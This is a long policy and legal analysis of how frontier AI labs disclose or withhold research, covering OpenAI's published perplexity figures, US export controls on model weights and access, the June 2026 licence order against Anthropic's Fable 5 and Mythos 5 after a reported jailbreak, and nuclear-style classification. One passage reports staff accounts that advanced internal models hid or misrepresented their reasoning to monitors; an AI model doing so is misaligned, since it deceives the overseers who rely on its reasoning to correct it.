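OpenAI made a more surprising disclosure on 22 November, when its chief scientist published internal measurements of how well the company's models had learned from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Labs typically guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

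During pretraining a model reads text in small pieces called tokens and learns to predict the next one. Log-perplexity measures its average error on text it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A lower value means better prediction. On a held-out snapshot of OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model reached about 0.76, around the point when OpenAI's systems began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the recent model's to a choice among 2.1.

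Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* highlights a footnote in the essay where Pachocki wrote that progress on this measure had accelerated steeply in 2026, mainly because of long-term investment in research and computing and only partly because of automation. Outsiders would have struggled to learn this from public test scores.

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but he thought the need for shared safety standards was more urgent. He published them because he wanted labs to agree on common limits to development, which requires a common measure. Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* for sharing the information "at a real cost to itself". Hindustan Times noted that no equivalent figures were available from other labs.

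The disclosure shows how fast OpenAI is improving but not how it does so. Nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement, because the test text is OpenAI's own code. Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its average error per token. Suppose two models predict a file equally well overall, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. If the first scored 0.91, the second would score 0.70. That difference is as large as the gap between GPT-4 and the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, yet it would come entirely from how the text was split. Measuring error per character would remove this distortion.

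Pachocki listed the difficulty of comparing labs among the limits of his proposal, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. He also noted that the measure misses improvements made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. The essay is still the best example of a frontier lab publishing something that could shrink its lead, but it was one company's decision to release one set of numbers in support of a policy the company wanted.

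### Models kept inside the labs

Two days after the essay appeared, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything on the market and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some employees wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

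Her sources also described a safety finding that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Pachocki had said publicly that he expected methods of auditing models to deteriorate, but this more specific claim about unreleased systems reached the public through anonymous staff.

The article gives no measurement of the gap between internal and public models, and people who want training to stop have a reason to stress the danger. The mathematical results make the general claim easier to believe, since they came from models the public could not use. But the companies were still releasing products. Exame reports that OpenAI launched two GPT-6.2 models on 17 November, after postponing an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. Neither company had announced a general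 halt. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

A delay between finishing a model and selling it was already normal in 2025, when OpenAI said it would not release a model with gold-medal performance in a leading mathematics competition for months. AI Frontiers gave a commercial reason to expect longer delays: if a model speeds up AI research, selling access to it would also help the company's competitors. The employees in the Axios report instead describe fear of what the models might do. Outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart, because in both cases the company releases nothing.

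### Why labs publish some things and withhold others

Publishing helps a company recruit researchers who might otherwise stay at a university, because they build their reputations on papers. It also earns the lab credit for its discoveries and lets outsiders find its mistakes for free. But secrecy protects a lead over competitors. Each new model may be ahead for only a few months, so a training method is worth most while a rival could still copy it.

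Money can partly compensate researchers for not being able to publish. The essay by Stanford HAI's directors mentions reports that Meta offered leading AI researchers packages of around $100 million or more. A company willing to pay that much can probably persuade many people to work without publishing. Some of their knowledge still spreads when they change jobs.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies may treat their computing resources as a competitive advantage. They also argue that the wide range of scores suggests companies choose how much to disclose, because IBM faced much the same conditions and scored 95 out of 100. But IBM sells mainly to businesses and isn't competing to build the most capable model, so it risks less by being open. Its score shows that disclosure is feasible, but not that OpenAI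 could disclose as much at the same risk.

AI companies have reasons both to share safety research and to withhold it. An accident at one lab could bring regulation or public anger on all of them, so each has a reason to share what it learns. But customers also value reliability, so a lab that has solved a safety problem may prefer that its rivals have not. Makers of autonomous vehicles have faced the same choice. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that these companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

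These incentives explain most of what the labs do. A proof or a paper on model deception brings credit and does little to help a competitor train its next model, so companies are willing to publish it. A training recipe would help a competitor directly. Pachocki's figures fall between these two cases, and he had to argue that safety justified publishing them.

### What outsiders cannot check

When a lab announces that a new training technique has made its model much better at programming, the improvement might come from the technique, from more data or computing, or from test problems that ended up in the training data. Another group could use the code and data to change one factor at a time and see which mattered. If the lab doesn't share them, the group can only test the finished product, and it may not know whether the company has changed that product since the announcement.

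The same problem affects claims about safety. A company may report that a safeguard blocks nearly all dangerous requests, but an outsider who cannot repeat the test does not know which requests the company tried. Help Net Security notes that independent validation has historically helped identify weaknesses and unexpected behaviour, and that limits on access narrow the scope of that validation.

Cost, as well as secrecy, makes frontier work hard to repeat. AI Frontiers put the cost of training a frontier model at close to $1 billion in 2025, so few groups could have repeated the work even with complete instructions. But researchers can test many ideas on small models if they know about them. Stanford HAI's directors trace modern AI to results and tools of this kind, such as the back-propagation algorithm used to train neural networks and the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, both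 of which graduate students could use. When a method stays inside a company, other groups may spend months rediscovering it, and students learn techniques that the leading labs have already abandoned.

### Which results are ordinarily published

NSDD-189 defines fundamental research by whether its results are ordinarily published and shared, so a single disclosure does not make otherwise secret work fundamental research. By this test, the training methods and flagship model weights of the leading American labs are proprietary. Mathematical findings made with their models are much closer to ordinary published science. Some of the labs' safety research also qualifies, though outsiders cannot tell how much. Evaluation results fit the directive's wording better than its purpose, because companies share the scores without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests.

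The publication assumption therefore fails for only some outputs, but these include the two with the greatest security value, a frontier model's weights and the method used to train it. A foreign intelligence service would gain far more from either than from a published proof. Officials have little reason to restrict most of the results that labs share freely.

The directive separately excludes work whose owners restrict the results for commercial reasons, which makes it hard to read "ordinarily" as referring to the whole field. On that reading, an American lab's unpublished method might count as research that scientists ordinarily share, because Chinese labs publish training methods and release weights. Those releases are more relevant to how long an American lab's methods stay secret. If open-weight models catch up with closed ones in about four months, some of what the lab withholds may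 soon be available from someone else.

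## Export law: how keeping research private brings it under control

A lab that keeps a result private gives up an exclusion from export law. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exclude fundamental research regardless of who funds it, so a company that publishes can benefit just as a university can. If the company keeps the work secret, the department gains authority over it and may be able to restrict which of the company's own staff can see it.

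### The exclusion and the companies it covers

The exclusion rests on two sections of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024). Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software falls outside the EAR once its owner makes it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The section also covers manuscripts intended for publication, so an author may send one to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers before it appears.

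Under section 734.8, technology or software that arises during fundamental research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. The definition of fundamental research closely follows the one in NSDD-189, but adds that the researchers must not have accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". The research doesn't have to be funded by a federal grant or done at a university.

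The 2013 edition of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules had a separate clause on corporate research. It treated company scientists' work as fundamental research as long as they were free to publish "without restriction or delay based on proprietary concerns". In 2016 BIS replaced its separate clauses for different kinds of institution with one test for everybody. Companies are still covered by Note 2 to section 734.8(a), under which results become subject to the EAR once a "researcher, institution or company" decides to keep them "restricted or proprietary".

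The rules let a company hold back a paper briefly to protect its patent rights, and let a sponsor check that the paper doesn't reveal secrets the sponsor supplied. They make no similar allowance for a delay that protects a competitive lead. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on strategic AI papers would therefore probably make those results subject to the EAR until the embargo ended, at least for work done in the United States, even if DeepMind had always meant to publish them.

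### Subject to the EAR, but often without a licence

Being "subject to the EAR" means only that BIS has jurisdiction. Whether someone needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. BIS keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology, and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An item that matches no entry can generally go abroad without a licence, unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted. American companies hold a lot of proprietary information that is subject to the EAR, and their staff lawfully share much of it with foreign colleagues every day.

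BIS can change this for a single company by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that a particular kind of transfer now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the usual proposal and public comment. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes that BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Inside a lab, the rule on deemed exports matters most. It treats a disclosure to a foreign person as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A researcher on a work visa is a foreign person. Place of birth is irrelevant, so a researcher born in Shanghai who has become an American citizen or permanent resident is not a foreign person, and colleagues can speak to her freely.

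There is little good evidence on how many lab researchers are in the second position. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) estimates that foreign nationals make up over half of the researchers at top AI companies, and that unvetted Chinese nationals make up "perhaps as much as 50%" of all researchers there. The institute supports the controls, and its second figure is hard to believe alongside the first, because almost every foreign researcher would have to be Chinese. But even if only a third of researchers were foreign nationals, a licence requirement covering all of them would badly disrupt a lab's work.

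### One training method, three decisions

Suppose a researcher at a lab in San Francisco finds a way to train an equally capable model with half the computation. She wants to discuss it with a colleague at the next desk, an Indian citizen on a work visa.

If the lab intends to publish the method and leaves her free to do so, the method is outside the EAR from the start. She may explain all of it to her colleague and show him the draft paper and the code. Under the EAR, she could also explain it to a professor in Beijing. But the exclusion covers only what the research produces. If a supplier had given the lab unpublished details of a controlled chip in confidence, and her explanation depended on them, she might need a licence to share them. A lab that seldom publishes its training methods would be wise to record its decision to publish this one, since BIS might otherwise doubt that it had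 meant to.

If the lab decides to keep the method secret, the method becomes subject to the EAR, and telling her colleague about it counts as an export to India. She can probably still tell him everything, because the control list has no entry for methods of training AI models. But BIS could send the lab a letter requiring a licence for that method. She would then have to stop discussing it with him until BIS granted one, though the letter would have little effect on what he had already learned.

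The lab might instead keep the method secret for a year and then publish it. During that year, the colleague may hear about it under the same rules as if the lab never planned to publish. When the lab lifts its restrictions, the results qualify as fundamental research again, under another note to section 734.8, and she may tell anyone. The note applies only once the restrictions have ended, so publication would probably not excuse an unlicensed disclosure made while a licence was required.

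The method and its value to a foreign military are the same in each case, and only the lab's intentions differ. Treating the cases differently has a rationale, though it looks perverse as a way of protecting security. An export control can keep information from foreigners only while somebody is still withholding it. Once a method is in a journal, a licence requirement would burden Americans who wanted to discuss it without keeping it from foreigners. That rationale is weakest before publication, when a control could still work and the lab alone decides whether to publish the method and so put it beyond control.

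### Closed and open weights

Model weights are also subject to the EAR if a lab keeps them closed. A foreign colleague who can copy or inspect the weights has probably received an export, but he doesn't need a licence unless the control list has a relevant entry or BIS has sent a letter requiring one. He could therefore lose access if BIS later adds an entry or sends a letter.

If the lab posts the weights for anyone to download and pass on, they are outside the EAR, so the colleague may have them. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) points out that whether an open model counts as published depends on its licence, so a company that forbids users to redistribute the weights might not qualify. Before the release date, the company could still share the weights with foreign staff under section 734.8, provided the model came out of fundamental research. A company that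 regularly releases its models has a better claim to this than one that normally sells access.

Section 734.7 doesn't require an owner to ask permission before publishing. On the text of the rules, a lab that needed a licence to show its weights to a dozen foreign employees could therefore remove that requirement by publishing them worldwide. BIS would probably reply that the upload was itself an unlicensed export, because the weights were not yet public when the lab sent them.

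BIS can also make exceptions to the rule that published material falls outside the EAR, and it has done so for some encryption software and certain gun files. Since 2020, a file ready to produce a firearm on a computer-controlled machine tool has remained subject to the EAR even after someone posts it online. Model weights are more like such a file than a journal article, because the recipient only has to load them to use them. BIS has not so far applied this precedent to weights.

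### The 2025 control on closed weights

BIS tried once to put model weights on the control list. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, it released the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. According to Mondaq, BIS believed that no existing model met the conditions but expected some to do so soon.

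Sending such weights to any country would have required a licence. BIS would normally have approved exports to a short list of allies, such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and refused most others, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained on certain American-controlled hardware. It exempted some releases to the labs' own permanent employees.

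Published weights were exempt whatever their size. A closed model built on an open one was also exempt if the additional training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the training total, whichever was higher. So was any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest open model.

For example, suppose the largest open model had been trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ would exceed the threshold but would not be controlled. One trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would need a licence, but only until another developer published an even larger model.

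The reasoning was that guarding a model achieves little when a better one is free to download. But the number of operations used in training is an imperfect measure of capability. A lab with the training method from the earlier example could build a more capable model with fewer operations, and the rule would have exempted that model. The more efficient a lab's secret methods were, the more capable its models could be while remaining exempt.

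The rule never had much effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The Commerce Department complained of "burdensome new regulatory requirements", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Most of the public opposition had come from chipmakers and from countries that faced limits on the chips they could buy, so the withdrawal shows little about what the administration thought of controlling model weights. The administration didn't formally rescind the rule for another 18 months, so ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations in June 2026, when the Commerce Department acted against two of Anthropic's models without using it.

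### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to selected users, but it had more safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. Within days, a company trusted by both Anthropic and the government showed officials a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the company as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official, quoted by Axios, who said the government tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

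At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, requiring a licence for any export of either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Because the letter was an "is informed" letter, the requirement took effect at once.

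Anthropic couldn't identify and block only foreign users at short notice, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". The licence system was limited to foreigners, but in practice it led to a worldwide recall that also cut off American customers, whom the letter did not restrict.

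Even if Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans, each business customer would have had to find every internal tool that passed requests to the models and check the nationality of everyone who used it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a deemed export could occur inside a customer's own office if an engineer from abroad used such a tool.

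The letter barred foreign nationals at Anthropic from the model. They presumably included some of the people best placed to fix the jailbreak, so the government can't have wanted this effect. Rozenshtein points out that a lasting restriction of this kind would also make it very hard for American labs to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on.

The government began to ease the restrictions on 26 June, when Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic said the approved organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to Mayer Brown, the letter did not exempt Fable 5. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, for a small group, while Fable 5, the public version, remained unavailable.

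On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He told Anthropic in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, to disclose malicious use of the models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

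These commitments resemble the terms of a research grant more closely than anything in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic does. They cover reporting and the release of results, and they extend to models Anthropic had not yet built. But a university sees the terms of a grant before it takes the money, whereas Anthropic negotiated while its best models were switched off. In return for the commitments, it regained the freedom to sell its own product.

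### What each side said about the danger

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Sacks also said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export law only after the company refused. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Baran reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns.

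Anthropic gave a very different account. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that Fable's safeguards had undergone thousands of hours of testing before launch, some of it with the US government. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

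Outsiders can't settle this disagreement, because neither side published the jailbreak. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is a serious point if accurate, since the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But a demonstration that found only minor flaws doesn't rule out finding major ones with the same technique. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was obstructing legitimate defensive work, and their objection holds whichever side was right about the jailbreak.

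### Whether access to a model is an export

The legal dispute is over whether anything subject to export controls crosses the border when a person in Toronto sends Fable a question and receives an answer. The weights stay on a server that Anthropic controls, and the user never sees the weights, the model's design or its source code. If nothing controlled crossed the border, Commerce had no export to license.

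Rozenshtein says the department might have meant to control the weights, the model's answers, or any access to the running model. He thinks the weights fit the law best because they are the actual technology. A control on the weights alone would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees but not its ordinary customers. He considered the government's legal framework at least plausible when he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

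Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which draws on the published text, is more sceptical. Lutnick required a licence to send the models themselves abroad or release them to foreign nationals. But a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. On this reading, letting a foreign national in California use Fable was not an export of any kind. The essay accepts, however, that giving employees direct access to the weights probably is a release.

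BIS's guidance also supports the critics. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access by foreigners. Legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, so the bill doesn't prove that BIS lacked this power already. But BIS had urged Congress to pass it, which counts against the department's current claim that it didn't need the bill.

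The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek do this with its models. If enough answers let a competitor reproduce much of what the model can do, the answers arguably release the technology bit by bit. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. An expert can often reconstruct a program's source code, slowly, from the version that a computer runs, yet the EAR exclude that version from deemed exports. The comparison is persuasive for an ordinary user who asks a few hundred questions. It is less persuasive for a company that sends millions, because the company is then actually extracting the model's abilities, and a court might not regard the risk as merely theoretical.

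Another possible argument is that the models' answers are themselves technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so working instructions for a controlled cyber weapon could qualify, and Anthropic sends its answers to users. It then wouldn't matter whether the user had received the model. But this argument would justify blocking only particular answers, and Lutnick blocked the models entirely. He also didn't identify any controlled item that the answers would help to build. To defend a complete ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, so the legal question would again depend on the disputed jailbreak.

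The two provisions Lutnick cited cause further difficulty. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give the claim of risk some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using a provision about a few countries to restrict every foreign person, including Canadians.

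Anthropic might also have argued that Fable was already "published". Harvard Law Review considers this defence plausible because Fable was so widely available. On its own the argument looks weak, since nobody outside the company had received the model. It works better as a reply if the department insists that using Fable amounts to receiving it. On that reading, Anthropic had released Fable to almost anyone who wanted it, and section 734.7 excludes material released to the public. The department could answer that Anthropic's terms restrict what users may do with the model. The argument wouldn't help with Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

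Other laws were no easier to use. The president's emergency economic powers cover a wider range of transactions than export law, and the Treasury already uses them to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", and a model that produces text may well qualify.

The strongest argument for the order is that a foreign hacker who can get a model to write working attack code has much of what he would gain by stealing the weights. A law that covers the weights but not access to the model therefore misses the way nearly everyone uses these models. This is a good reason for Congress to extend the law, but a weaker one for interpreting the existing rules to cover access, because companies had relied for years on official guidance that the rules did not.

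### What has followed since June

This episode is unlikely to lead to a court ruling on the question. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Legion's developers in Canada had lost access to Fable, and the company claimed that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control and emergency powers statutes. A week later the government withdrew the order, which left Legion little to challenge.

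The withdrawal didn't restore confidence abroad. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the shutdown showed allies they could lose a frontier model overnight and may push other countries towards open-weight models, including Chinese ones. If so, a control on closed American models would increase demand for models that export law cannot reach. The federal government has so far been reluctant to restrict open weights. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported in August that the administration's voluntary framework for reviewing new models, which grew out of an executive order of 2 June, apparently leaves out open-weight models.

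In November BIS took a broader view of its powers over remote access, this time for chips. A rule effective on 19 November requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs permission. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that the EAR did not cover computing power provided as a service, and that the Remote Access Security Act had still not become law. BIS also maintains that some of these services have been illegal since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief.

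The November rule makes it harder to argue that BIS has always regarded remote access as beyond its reach. But it leaves the question about Fable open, because BIS attached the control to exported chips and treated a change in their use as a new transfer. The rule affects models only indirectly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the requirement can apply when a data centre's customer supplies advanced models to a Chinese company. A lab that runs its models on chips in the United States has not exported any chips, so this reasoning would not cover it.

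The same rule finally removed ECCN 4E091. Neither open nor closed weights now have their own entry on the control list, and labs have no published threshold for when a model needs a licence. BIS can still impose a licence requirement by letter. Mayer Brown suggests a more regular alternative, in which BIS would identify the technical features that concern it and publish a temporary entry that applied to every developer. Labs would then know in advance whether they needed a licence, as they would have under the 2025 rule.

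A letter also works only against a model that officials know about. Lutnick named Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor in late June that the order did not cover. A foreign employee who could not use Mythos 5 might therefore have been free to use a better model. The institute estimates that leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Commerce has legal authority over a company's unpublished work, but the law does not require the company to tell the department that the work exists.

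## Classification: whether the state can make a private discovery secret

Export law limits who may receive a lab's unpublished work, but it gives officials no clear way to stop the lab from publishing. Classification would give them one, and NSDD-189 prescribes it when federally funded research needs control. In those cases, an agency classifies work it has paid for. A company that makes a discovery with its own money and staff has not agreed to classification, and officials have no general power to declare its discovery secret.

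### What officials may classify

Most classification rests on an executive order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in December 2009 (text on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page), allows an official to classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. The information must fall into one of eight categories. And the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage.

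Frontier AI research could meet most of these conditions. The categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and an official could readily describe the harm if a hostile government obtained a lab's best model. Ownership is the obstacle, because when a researcher at a private lab halves the computation needed to train a model, the government neither owns the method nor ordered it. "Control" sounds broader, but regulating the lab may not give the government control of the method either. An earlier White House order on classification defined control as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it. If the word still has that meaning, an official couldn't establish control merely by pointing to a licence requirement.

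The order also forbids classifying basic research information "not clearly related to the national security". This protects a lab less than it appears to, because much of a lab's training work is applied research, and an official who wanted to classify an algorithm would already believe it was clearly related to security. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, but a company can't enforce that rule in court.

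A lab's work can still become classified when the lab works for the government. A contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Agencies can also classify their own findings about a model, as with the classified benchmarking process that a White House order called for in June 2026. But a classified government report on what Mythos can do doesn't make its weights classified, because the government didn't produce them.

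No later order appears to have changed this. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of possible controls on AI research, still relies on Obama's order. A June 2026 presidential memorandum, summarised in Akin's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), concerns the security of computer systems that hold classified information, not what officials may classify.

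Mark and Scher mention a 1917 statute that let the Commissioner of Patents keep certain privately developed patents secret. Such a power covers only inventions that someone tries to patent, so a lab can avoid it by keeping its training methods as trade secrets.

### Restricted Data

The large exception is nuclear science, where scientists kept secrets before any law required it. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a physicist at Columbia University, began urging colleagues to withhold papers on nuclear fission for fear that Nazi Germany would build a bomb. Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American rules, describes how an admiral suggested in April 1940 that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. One of the papers they withheld showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. That result was essentially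 one measurement, which a researcher could have memorized. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, so they ignored it for the rest of the war and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

Congress put nuclear secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data. The 1954 version of the Act defines the category as data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the 1946 Act would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found the boundary too hard to draw, so the final Act controlled both.

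Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, without a decision by any official. This is true no matter who produced it. A physicist could in principle work out a weapon design at home and then have no right to keep her own notes, because she lacked a security clearance. The Act forbids her to communicate the discovery to anyone without authorisation, but not to make it.

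In 1998 the Energy Department added a safeguard for private inventors. Its regulations require the secretary or deputy secretary of energy to decide personally and in writing before the department classifies privately generated information as Restricted Data. The inventor therefore gets a definite decision from a named official, much as a university does under NSDD-189. But this safeguard is hard to reconcile with a statute under which the information was secret all along.

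### How the government has used this power

In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

In the 1960s four companies doing private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, also stopped when the AEC asked them to. They had begun the work with permits from the commission that gave them access to Restricted Data. The 1998 regulation was first used in June 2001, when the secretary of energy declared certain privately generated information about SILEX, a method of separating isotopes with lasers, to be Restricted Data. A lab's training method, if classified, would likewise be a private process made secret after its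 invention, but the secretary could classify the SILEX information only because Congress had made uranium enrichment a restricted subject decades earlier.

KMS Fusion is a closer parallel to a frontier lab, because investors funded an ambitious programme in a field the government also cared about. According to the GAO, Congress's auditor, the company was formed in 1971 to develop laser fusion. In this process, a laser heats the surface of a small fuel pellet. The surface flies outward, and the recoil compresses the rest to as much as 100 times the density of a normal solid. Atoms in the hot, compressed fuel then fuse and release energy. Some of the same physics applies to hydrogen bombs.

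The idea came from Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Scienceline reports that he returned from a Soviet fusion conference in 1968 enthusiastic about lasers, but couldn't interest the AEC. The Defense Department paid for theoretical studies, and when his simulations looked promising he approached Keeve Siegel, an entrepreneur who went on to found KMS Fusion. In an oral history published by the American Institute of Physics, Brueckner recalled going to the AEC's director of classification once Siegel understood what the work implied. The company sought patents and got the AEC's approval to continue.

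The commission had a basis for getting involved. Under the AEC's *Classification Bulletin WNP-28* (1969), classified information about a laser was Restricted Data insofar as it disclosed how to use the laser for atomic weapons, to make special nuclear material or to produce energy from such material. KMS's fuel was not uranium or plutonium, so the weapons connection probably mattered most. *KMS Fusion* (2015), a post on the personal blog Last Tech Age and so a weak source, reports that officials justified classifying Brueckner's approach by pointing to his time at Los Alamos. If that is right, they treated the idea as partly a product of government secrets rather than as a purely private discovery.

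KMS produced the first American neutrons from laser fusion on 1 May 1974, before the government's laboratories did, and soon began sending funding proposals to the AEC. Secrecy in the field lasted much longer. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) describes foreign researchers finally seeing detailed American results after the Energy Department decided in December 1993 to declassify parts of the work.

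The only private party to fight the government in court over Restricted Data was *The Progressive*, a magazine. In 1979 it planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and collected publicly available information. According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?*, the government argued that the danger came from combining certain concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published essentially the same information, so no higher court decided whether Warren was right.

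The government usually got its way by asking. That is poor evidence that it would have won in court, because the people it asked often needed something from it, such as a permit, a clearance or approval for their research. A frontier lab with large defense contracts may feel similar pressure. But Anthropic refused to change two contract terms at the risk of losing most of its defense business, which suggests that a request would not always be enough.

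### Nuclear secrets in a model

Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI models. Information can be Restricted Data no matter who produces it, and Morland's case suggests that assembling public facts into a workable design can create it. A language model assembles facts from a vast amount of text. If it explained how to build a nuclear weapon, the company running it might be communicating Restricted Data, even if every fact in the answer was already public. The Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to examine what the model produces, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop somebody about to break the law.

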